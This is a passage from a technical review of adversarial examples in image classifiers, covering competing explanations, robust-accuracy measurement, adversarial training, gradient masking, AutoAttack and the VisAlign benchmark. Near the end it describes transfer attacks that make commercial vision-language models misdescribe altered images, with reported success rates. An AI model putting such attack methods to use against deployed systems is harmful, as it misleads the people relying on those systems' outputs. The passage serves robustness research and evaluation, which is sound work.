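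Wallace's explanation is distillation, meaning that the wrong labels carry information about the network that assigned them, so a new network can partly reconstruct that network. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this but say that the new network learns features from the old one. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear on green backgrounds. A new network that learns "green means frog" from this mistake will do better on real frogs. On this reading, distillation from adversarial examples works only if the perturbations alter features that are useful on real images.

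Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a different problem. With random targets, an image's visible content is unrelated to its new label, so pushing a robust feature even slightly towards the target creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target images using only ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so robust features may account for more of that result than Goh's comparison implies. On the fixed-target images, the same method gave 6.81%, which is below chance. Visible features there point to the wrong class and a small perturbation can't reverse them, so the objection doesn't undermine the fixed-target experiment.

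Goh also found a gap in the definitions. A robust, useful feature, such as the blueness of the sky, can be combined with a fragile measure of static unrelated to the label. The combination is useful because of the sky and fragile because of the static, so it counts as a non-robust feature although it contains no hidden information. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and called the definition vacuous, because every collection of images has non-robust features under it. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the definition admits such mixtures, but argue that their results rule out mixtures as the explanation. They reason that an attack on the mixture would flip only the static, so a network trained on the fixed-target images would learn to link blue sky with the wrong class.

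Nakkiran's main contribution was a way to make adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful. Each step of the attack pushes one network towards the target label while pushing ten separately trained networks towards the correct label. The finished perturbation should therefore contain only what is peculiar to the network under attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity ε of 8/255:

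| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it targets | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gets the same wrong label from a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network trained on the images: correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network trained on the images: the shifted wrong labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's images learned the visible shapes with their wrong labels, and gave those wrong labels to three quarters of the test set. This also partly answers Wallace. Nakkiran's images have the original network's labels, as the PGD images do, but a new network can't reconstruct the original from them, so consistent labels alone are not enough for reconstruction.

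Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a network's accidental faults won't remove the problem. They also pointed out that the perturbations from which a network learned nothing were the ones that didn't transfer, as their account of transfer would predict. Both points seem right. But the strength of the effect seems to depend on the attack. In the PGD column, too, the new network followed the visible shapes (40.4%) more often than the perturbations (23.7%). With an L2 attack, it followed the perturbations (33.2%) more often than the shapes (27.3%).

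Nakkiran also built a problem in which every reasonable feature is robust. The images are all black or all white, with values of −1 or 1 plus a little noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand perturbations up to ε = 0.9. A deep network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, and perturbations of ε = 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

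### Features that share space

In their 2025 superposition hypothesis, Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples more to how a network stores features. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if few of them are active at once, but their directions must then overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary images, but an attacker can choose many features that overlap with the same target and activate each a little, so that the interference adds up.

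Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks of that size, where they controlled the overlap by changing how often each feature occurred. Vulnerability generally rose with overlap. Adversarial training reduced the overlap, and in one comparison the interference between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Nobody can yet set the overlap directly in full-size ImageNet networks, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition, though the evidence is indirect.

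They explain the mislabelled-image experiment by saying that a perturbation activates a mixture of useful features because those features overlap. A new network could then learn something useful from the perturbation even if its pattern of static never occurs in a photograph of a deer.

### Confident labels for noise

A classifier that relies on faint patterns may also detect them in images that show nothing recognizable. Goodfellow and colleagues called inputs that a person would place in none of the available classes "rubbish class" examples. Their maxout network classified 98.35% of pure noise images as digits, with a mean confidence of 92.8% in those errors. A CIFAR-10 network wrongly assigned a class to 93.4% of noise images, labelling about half of these as frogs and none as aeroplanes. When Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step to the noise to get a class of their choice,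 they succeeded 75.3% of the time on average and 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes, the hardest class.

The softmax function is partly the cause, since it has to divide a probability of 1 among the digits. With a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, the error rate fell to 68%. The noise was also unlike any image file, because its values followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and only about a third of them lay in the valid range from 0 to 1.

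In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, released in March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli studied the same overreach among valid images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as every possible image that the network assigns to that class with a confidence above 0.9:

$$\text{PM} = \{x \in [0,1]^D \;:\; p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

Here D is the number of values in an image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To draw a sample, they start with an image of random values between 0 and 1. They take gradient steps that raise the probability of a class such as "cat", clipping the values to the valid range after each step, and stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. This is a targeted attack that starts from noise and has no limit ε on the size of the perturbation.

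They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

For three directions with variances of 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. With variances of 4, 1 and 1 it is 36/18 = 2, and with 100, 1 and 1 it is 1.04, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

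The samples from normally trained networks spread out in almost every direction available, while photographs of the same classes vary mainly in 10 to 20:

| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio, network's samples | Participation ratio, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
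| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

For ImageNet, the researchers lowered the confidence threshold to 0.8. CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption, so for CLIP they required a similarity of at least 0.6 instead of a probability. CLIP's samples looked like noise, and captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" did not give a lower dimension than a string of random letters did.

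A second measure, which estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. It underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is extremely large, so the true difference is probably larger.

### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region which extends in nearly every direction must come close to every image, including photographs of other classes. They work this out for a region shaped like an ellipsoid with d dimensions, at a random position among images with D values. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

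$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \left(\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}\right)^2$$

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6, and the ellipsoid can't reduce the distance in any of the D − d directions in which it has no extent. Each of those directions therefore adds 1/6. In the other d directions, the distance is whatever remains beyond the ellipsoid's edge.

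With D = 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid that extends in only a few dimensions and about 50 for one that extends in all 3,072. The formula itself gives about 11 for the full-dimensional case because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.

The model supports the argument qualitatively, but its distances are too large to explain real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7.1, while changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves an image only 1.7. The real regions must come much closer to photographs than these ellipsoids do, and dimension alone doesn't explain why.

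### Does high dimension cause the vulnerability?

If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds that are lower in dimension and lie further from any given image. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them built to resist attacks, and found clear correlations supporting both predictions. None of the networks had been trained to reduce the dimension. In the most robust ones, the participation ratio fell to about 250, still far above the 10 for photographs. ImageNet networks followed the same trend. Starting the search from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances but much the same ranking of networks.

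These correlations fit the hypothesis, but they could also arise because adversarial training reduces the network's slopes, which would change robustness, distance and dimension together without dimension having any effect of its own. In a steep network, a few small steps carry a noise image past 0.9, so the finished samples are almost the same as the noise they started from, and noise spreads out in every direction. A million random images, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,060, which is the figure for the normally trained CIFAR-10 network. In a robust network with gentle slopes, each image has to move further, towards patterns the samples share, which lowers the participation ratio and increases the measured distance.

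The fixed threshold of 0.9 adds to the difficulty because it selects unusually extreme images for a robust network and ordinary ones for a standard network. Robust networks typically assign a probability of only 60% to 70% to CIFAR-10 photographs that they label correctly, while standard networks often assign 95% or more. Researchers could set the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence and see whether the correlation holds. A stronger test would be to train a network to lower the dimension directly, without adversarial examples, and then attack it.

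### Are photographs a fair measure of human concepts?

The comparison also assumes that photographs make up all the images people would confidently call a cat, but that set is much larger and includes drawings, cats in unnatural colours, and photographs with heavy grain. CIFAR-10 is a sample of photographs people took, whereas the network's samples come from a search through all possible images.

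Averaging each cat photograph with a different random noise image would probably leave many of the cats recognisable. If the photographs' pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the blended pictures have a participation ratio of roughly 50, five times that of the photographs alone. A search that started from noise and stopped once a person saw a cat might give an even higher ratio.

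CLIP usually gives a photograph and a simple caption such as "an image of a cat" a similarity of only about 0.3, so a threshold of 0.6 also excludes most photographs of real cats from its "cat" region.

These problems cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence. People would not call the noise samples cats under any threshold, but a normally trained network labels them cats with 90% confidence. The comparison with the most robust networks is less certain, because a ratio of 250 is not so far above what a fairer measure of human concepts might give. The researchers thought a few samples from these networks looked like horses, dogs or deer, and those samples came from the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140.

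### Where the explanations agree and differ

All of these explanations keep the arithmetic of the linear argument, in which many small changes add up. Boundary tilting and non-robust features describe much the same geometry, a boundary that is sensitive to directions in which photographs vary little. They differ on whether those directions help classify new images. The fixed-target experiment shows that some do, and Nakkiran's images show that others don't. As expected, perturbations that use the helpful directions transferred to other networks, and those that use accidental ones did not.

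Perceptual manifolds are also compatible with non-robust features. A network that recognises cats partly by a faint texture will accept noise as a cat when that texture is added to it. Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features can't explain why a robust network's whole region becomes more compact. But a network that has stopped responding to thousands of faint patterns would accept far fewer noise images, so the feature explanation also predicts a more compact region.

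The explanations make different predictions about what would make a network robust. According to Ilyas and colleagues, changing the training images can be enough, though accuracy may suffer if the discarded patterns carried real information. Gorton and Lewis's hypothesis implies that a network would be more robust if it had enough room to store its features separately. Salvatore and colleagues hold that no method can work unless it lowers the dimension of the perceptual manifolds. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on filtered images would be a good test of this last claim, since it became robust without seeing an adversarial example. If its participation ratio were still near 3,060, low dimension could not be a requirement for robustness.

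Low dimension may not be sufficient either. The radial basis function network of 2014 was never confident about noise, yet FGSM fooled it on more than half of the digits. An attack succeeds if it makes a wrong label the most likely one, even at low confidence. The network's confidence in these errors was so low that the digits would fall outside every perceptual manifold, which includes only inputs classified with at least 90% confidence.

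## How often classifiers are fooled, and how this is measured

Researchers measure how often an attack fools a classifier by counting its successes on a test set, and they report the result as robust accuracy or a fooling rate. Both measures depend on the attack as much as on the classifier.

### Robust accuracy and fooling rate

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a model still labels correctly under a stated attack and ε. Write f(x) for the label a model gives to image x, and A(x) for the altered image that attack A produces within the limit ε. For N test images with correct labels $y_i$,

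$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The fooling rate, or attack success rate, usually leaves out images that the model got wrong before the attack. If those images stay wrong,

$$\text{fooling rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack reduces that to 60. The robust accuracy is 60% and the error rate under attack is 40%, but the fooling rate is 25%, because the attack changed 20 of the 80 correct answers.

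The choice of denominator matters most for weak attacks. Kurakin and colleagues attacked one Inception v3 network by altering images in many small steps, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels in total, then tested the images on a second network with the same design. The second network mislabelled 32% of all the images, but only 13% of those that had fooled the first. Most of the 32% were photographs that such a network mislabels even without an attack.

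### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

What a defender wants to know is the share of images that no allowed perturbation can turn into an error:

$$\text{true robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big]$$

Robust accuracy counts an image as correct only if no allowed perturbation δ fools the classifier. With an ε of 8 levels, each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take up to 17 whole-number levels, so the photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, possible versions. An attack tries only a tiny fraction of them. When it fails, there may be no perturbation that works, or the attack may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as the true value.

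Using several attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. If one attack fools a model on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on images 31 to 60, the robust accuracies are 60% and 70%. An attacker who can use either one fools the model on images 1 to 60, which lowers robust accuracy to 40%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) places the heavier burden of proof on the defender, who has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs only one that does.

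For very small networks, a defender can check every allowed perturbation at once. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) did this for a small MNIST network using mixed-integer linear programming. At ε = 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, accuracy under PGD attack was 97.53%, and the exact method verified 96.8%, so PGD had missed very little. At ε = 0.3 the calculation was too large to finish, and the researchers could not verify networks for larger images at all.

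### Training on FGSM images

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against its current state. FGSM was fast enough to make this practical. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the usual loss J with a mixture:

$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\,J\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

The first term is the loss on the clean image, and the second is the loss on its FGSM version with the original label. They set α to 0.5, so both terms counted equally.

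On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training reduced the error rate on FGSM digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained on random noise hardly improved, which rules out the possibility that training on any kind of noise would have worked as well. Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training to searching through noisy versions of an image for the ones that are hard to classify.

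Adversarial training also slightly reduced errors on clean digits. A larger network trained this way had an average error rate of 0.782% on the test set, compared with 1.14% for the same network without adversarial training. On the FGSM digits that the trained network misclassified, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

In the 2014 results, the network trained against FGSM misclassified 19.6% of FGSM digits computed with the original network's gradients, but only 17.9% of those computed with its own. An attacker with the model's own gradients should do at least as well as one using another model's. The gap is small, but it deserved more attention as an early sign that FGSM had become a poor attack on networks trained against it.

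### Label leaking

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues used adversarial training on ImageNet and produced a network that, oddly, classified attacked photographs more accurately than clean ones. They replaced half of each batch of 32 photographs with adversarial versions, and drew ε at random for each image because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that ε. With FGSM as the attack in both training and testing, the network labelled 76.6% of clean photographs correctly, and between 86.2% and 88.7% of attacked ones.

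Kurakin and colleagues used the term "label leaking" for an effect in which an attack makes a classifier more accurate, so the result is not a measure of robustness. FGSM computes its step from the correct label, so the signs in the perturbation depend on that label. The step is simple enough that a network can learn which sign patterns go with which labels, and then use the perturbation to identify the correct label.

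They recommended testing with attacks that never use the correct label. When they trained and tested with a single step towards the least likely class instead, the network's accuracy fell under attack, as expected, from 77.3% on clean photographs to between 72.0% and 73.4%. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes their explanation, because its networks also did better on attacked images when the attack did not use the true label. It suggests that after one-step training, a step along the gradient can lower the loss for some values of ε. Both explanations could be correct, and either would make the FGSM score an unreliable measure of robustness.

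Kurakin and colleagues also examined the 2014 MNIST classifier and found it leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 digits. Leaking therefore can't explain most of the fall from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Removing the leak didn't make the ImageNet network robust. The table gives the accuracy of a network trained on images perturbed by a single step towards the least likely class, both under that single-step attack and under a version that takes many small steps.

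| Attack on the trained network | ε = 2 levels | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Against the many-step attack, which computes 20 gradients, the network without adversarial training scored at most 6 percentage points lower than the adversarially trained network, so the training gave almost no protection against it.

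### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how a network could do so well against one-step attacks and so badly against multi-step ones. One-step training teaches a network to have a low loss on the images that the one-step attack produces. The network can achieve this by becoming robust, so that no nearby image has a high loss. It can also achieve this by making its loss so irregular around each training image that the gradient there no longer leads to the high-loss images, which still exist. Researchers call the second outcome gradient masking.

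Suppose that raising a pixel lowers the loss slightly for the first 0.001 and then raises it steeply. FGSM uses only the slope at the starting point, so it lowers the pixel and misses the steep rise in loss. If a random nudge first raised the pixel by more than 0.001, it would be past the dip, and FGSM would raise it further.

Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea. It moves every pixel by ε/2 in a random direction, then takes a gradient step of ε/2 from there. They tried it on two Inception v3 networks at ε = 16/256, with these error rates:

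| Attack | Standard training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random half-step, then gradient half-step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One step computed on another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |

On the adversarially trained network, one random half-step more than doubled the error rate. It raised the error rate more than a second gradient step did, so the gradients near the photographs were less useful to the attacker than random directions. These gradients were larger on average than those of the standard network (0.17 against 0.10), so they had not shrunk toward zero.

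Tramèr and colleagues' own defence added perturbations to the training images, computed using other, fixed networks whose gradients the training couldn't distort. For Inception v3, this reduced the error rate under the worst of their transfer attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, but white-box attacks with many steps still succeeded.

### Defences that hide the gradient by design

One-step training masks gradients by accident. Athalye and colleagues found the same weakness built into published defences. They examined nine defences presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 with claims of white-box robustness. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that the defence makes missing, wrong, random or numerically unusable.

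A defence might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the classifier. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero, FGSM changes nothing, and the classifier is as accurate as it is on clean images. Athalye and colleagues solve this by running the image forwards through the real defence but computing the gradient as though rounding had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but it is accurate enough for an attack that takes many steps. Against defences that alter the image at random, they average the gradient over many random draws.

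Six of the seven defences fell to a robust accuracy between 0% and 9%. The seventh, on MNIST, kept 55%. These numbers are now history, but the warning signs that the researchers listed are still useful:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- Transfer attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradients find none.
- A much larger ε doesn't raise the success rate, or an attack with no limit at all still fails on some images.

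An evaluator can also run attacks that need no gradients. *Testing the limits*, by Zarras, Kollarou and colleagues, describes a kind that needs only the model's final label. It starts with an image altered so heavily that the model mislabels it, then shrinks the change while the label stays wrong.

### Training against the worst case

One of the two defences without obfuscated gradients was that of Mądry and colleagues, who had started from a definition of what a robust network should do. They wrote training as two nested problems:

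$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner problem, the attack, is to find the perturbation δ in the allowed set S that gives the highest loss. The outer problem, training, is to adjust the weights θ so that this highest loss is small on average. If the highest loss for an image is low enough, no allowed perturbation can change the label the classifier gives it. FGSM training uses the same formula but solves the inner problem crudely, in one step.

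Mądry and colleagues used PGD to search for the perturbations that maximize the loss, then trained on the resulting images. PGD may miss the true maximum, so their results were strong evidence of robustness, not a guarantee. Their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried, and more than 95% and 64% against transfer attacks. Athalye and colleagues' attacks reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 47% with ε = 0.031, consistent with the original claim.

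Training on adversarial examples from many-step attacks required much larger networks than ordinary classification does. Kurakin and colleagues had already tried it on ImageNet without any benefit, and suspected that their networks were too small. The other obstacle was computation, since a seven-step attack computes seven extra gradients for every image in every pass through the data.

### Catastrophic overfitting

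Researchers looked at FGSM training again because PGD training took so much computation. In 2020, Wong and colleagues reported that FGSM training could work after all if each attack started from a random point within ε of the image instead of the image itself. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them against PGD with 50 steps and 10 random starts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
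|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| The same, with a step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| The same, with a step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The zeros result from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes moderately robust at first. Then, within a couple of passes through the data, its accuracy under PGD falls to zero while its accuracy under FGSM keeps improving. Anyone who watched only the FGSM accuracy would think training was going well. The researchers detected the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on one small batch after each pass.

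"Fast Is Better than Free" claims that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. In the paper's own table, however, PGD training with the same speed-ups gave 4.6 percentage points higher accuracy under attack, though it took 69 minutes instead of 12.

Wong and colleagues thought that the collapse came from a lack of variety in the training perturbations. An FGSM step from the original image moves every pixel up or down by exactly ε, unless the slope for that pixel is zero. The network learns to resist only these extreme changes, and PGD did tend to fool it with changes between the extremes. A step of 16/255 is twice ε, so it carries every pixel to the edge of the allowed range from any starting point, which would explain why that version also failed.

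*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different reason, that a random start shortens the perturbation. With a step of ε, about half of the pixels end at the limit and the rest fall short of it, so the average L2 length is about 82% of a full FGSM step. The linear estimate is more accurate over a shorter distance, which improves the attack. This account also explains the failure at 16/255, where the perturbation does not get shorter.

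Results with larger perturbations support the second explanation. At ε = 16/255, a random start provides as much variety as before, but the linear estimate has to hold over twice the distance. Random-start training reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for PGD training. Random-start training can also fail when it runs for longer. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th but did not prevent it.

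### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020, a reported robust accuracy was hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly the evaluator had attacked the model. Croce and Hein responded that year with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case.

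RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began soon afterwards, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four strong ImageNet models, two of them from that leaderboard. All four were adversarially trained with three-step PGD. The perturbation limit is ε = 4/255, and the last column is calculated from the clean and AutoAttack accuracies.

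| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 41% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 24% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 22% |

AutoAttack's results were 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points lower than PGD's, so even 100 steps of PGD had slightly overstated robustness. The figures come from 1,000 images and have a margin of error of about 3 points either way, which is too wide to show whether Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L is more robust. Reznik and colleagues consulted the leaderboard in February 2025, and newer models may have overtaken both.

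Still, accuracy under attack has improved considerably. With changes of at most 4 levels, Kurakin and colleagues' many-step attack reduced an ordinary Inception v3 to 5.5% accuracy, while Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained ResNet-50 kept 30.18% under PGD in 2020. Swin-L keeps 62.3% under a harder test, but changes this small still make it mislabel more than one in five of the photographs it would otherwise label correctly.

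In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, up from 46% in 2017 against weaker attacks. They estimate that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with more data and computation. In a small test, people shown the attacked images that had fooled the best model also seemed to level off near 90%, because some of those images no longer clearly showed their original class. If so, part of the remaining gap comes from a flaw in the test, which counts images as adversarial examples even when the attack has changed what people see in them.

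### A defence that passed AutoAttack

AutoAttack's fixed settings make results comparable but prevent it from adapting to an unusual defence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024) tested this limitation with a defence that makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise and small shifts, and has the network classify the whole stack at once. The defence then combines predictions from the network's intermediate and final layers. An attack may make the final layer classify a picture of a dog as a car while the predictions from earlier layers still mostly favour a dog, so an attacker would have to fool many layers at many resolutions together.

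The defended network reportedly matched or beat the best adversarially trained models with a small fraction of the computation. Attacks on it also produced changes that people could recognise as the target class, instead of static, and this sign of robustness seemed hard to fake.

A few months later Zhang, Schlarmann, Carlini, Croce, Tramèr and colleagues published an independent re-evaluation. They found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. Using standard techniques adapted to the defence, they reduced its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. This result weakens the idea that recognisable perturbations are a reliable sign of a robust network.

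### CLIP and vision-language models

CLIP, which matches images to captions, classifies a photograph by choosing the best-fitting caption from a list. Training on many web images has made it fairly reliable on drawings, odd angles and poor lighting, but has given it no protection against small perturbations in white-box tests. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues reduced its ImageNet accuracy from about 75% to roughly zero with ε = 2/255. Adversarial training helps CLIP as it helps other networks. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues applied it during CLIP's original training on image-caption pairs, and report a robust accuracy on ImageNet about 20 percentage points above earlier robust versions.

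Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, use CLIP or a similar model to process the image. The companies behind the best-known vision-language models don't publish the weights, so outsiders can only attempt transfer attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, the 2026 study whose viewers flagged 42% of altered images at 16 levels, computed perturbations on open models and sent the images to commercial ones. An attack succeeded if the model's description of the altered picture was close enough to its description of a different picture chosen by the attacker. The study reports success rates of 100% on GPT-5, 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% on Claude 4.0.

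These percentages aren't directly comparable to the robust accuracies of ImageNet classifiers, because the perturbations were four times the size of those in the Swin-L test and the scoring used a similarity threshold instead of a correct label. The 30% for Claude may also reflect a poor match between Claude and the open models rather than greater robustness. The earlier version of the same attack reached only 8% on Claude. The results do show that systems far larger than a 2014 classifier still misdescribe pictures after changes that most viewers in that study did not flag.

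### When FGSM is still a useful test

A successful FGSM attack is as conclusive as any other, because anyone can check the altered image. FGSM also takes little compute, so it is a good first test for a network with ordinary training. If accuracy collapses after one step, a hundred-step attack isn't needed to show that the network is not robust. FGSM also works for rough comparisons between undefended networks. In 2025, Zarras and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD and two other attacks on five small networks and found that the simpler designs were sometimes more robust than the more complex ones.

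FGSM also transfers to other networks better than one would expect from its white-box results. Of the FGSM images that fooled one Inception v3 network with pixel changes of up to 16 levels, 56% fooled a second one, compared with 13% for the many-step attack towards the least likely class. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that taking many steps fits the perturbation too closely to the network used to produce it. Tramèr and colleagues also found FGSM to be the strongest transfer attack they tested. The attacks on commercial vision-language models use many steps and several source models, so FGSM no longer represents the strongest transfer attacks.

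High accuracy under FGSM is a misleading measure of robustness, especially when the network was trained on FGSM examples, rounds or randomises its input, or faces an attack computed from the correct label. The network may have learned to recognise a pattern in the perturbations, or its gradient may be useless to the attack. An evaluator can check this quickly by running PGD with random starts at the same ε.

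## Adversarial images as a test category in the VisAlign benchmark

Robust accuracy covers only images that belong to one of a classifier's classes, so a classifier can label all of those correctly under attack and still treat other images very differently from a person. A classifier with only ten mammal classes has to label a truck as one of them, while a person would answer that none fits. The *VisAlign* benchmark (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) also includes images that a classifier should refuse to classify. FGSM images make up one of its eight categories.

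### Ten mammals and an eleventh answer

The ten classes are tiger, rhinoceros, camel, giraffe, elephant, zebra, gorilla, kangaroo, bear and human. Lee and colleagues chose mammals because biologists define species more precisely than dictionaries define everyday objects. CIFAR-10, for example, has separate classes for "automobile" and "truck", although a dictionary definition of a car can cover trucks. The animals also had to be familiar to people recruited online, and two zoologists checked the final list. The eleventh possible answer is to abstain, for an image that shows none of the ten mammals or that nobody can make out.

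There are two test sets of 900 images each. Developers can run the open set themselves, but have to submit their model to be tested on the closed one. Both contain the same eight categories:

| Category | Content | Group | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary photographs of the ten mammals | Must-Act | 100 |
| 2 | The ten mammals in unlikely places, such as on the moon | Must-Act | 100 |
| 3 | Category 1 photographs altered with FGSM | Must-Act | 100 |
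| 4 | Other animals, objects and textures | Must-Abstain | 100 |
| 5 | Creatures that combine two animals | Must-Abstain | 100 |
| 6 | Close relatives of the ten, such as a donkey | Must-Abstain | 100 |
| 7 | Drawings, sculptures and other images that are not realistic photographs | Must-Abstain | 100 |
| 8 | Cropped, darkened, blurred or otherwise degraded photographs | Uncertain | 200 |

A model should name the animal in a Must-Act image and abstain on a Must-Abstain image. For an Uncertain image, its answer should match the mixture of answers people give. Lee and colleagues asked 134 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to classify each of these images. If 80 people answer "tiger" and 54 abstain, the human label is 0.60 for "tiger" and 0.40 for abstention. People answered consistently when they saw the same image twice, and they agreed substantially with one another.

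The researchers wanted these shares to be accurate to within 5 percentage points. Their formula for the number of people needed is roughly 4p(1 − p)/0.05², where p is the share who choose an answer. They set p to 1/11, as if people chose evenly among the eleven answers, which gives about 133. For an answer that half of the people choose, the formula gives 400. With only 134 people, the margin for such an answer is nearly 9 points, so the labels are least precise for the images people disagree about most.

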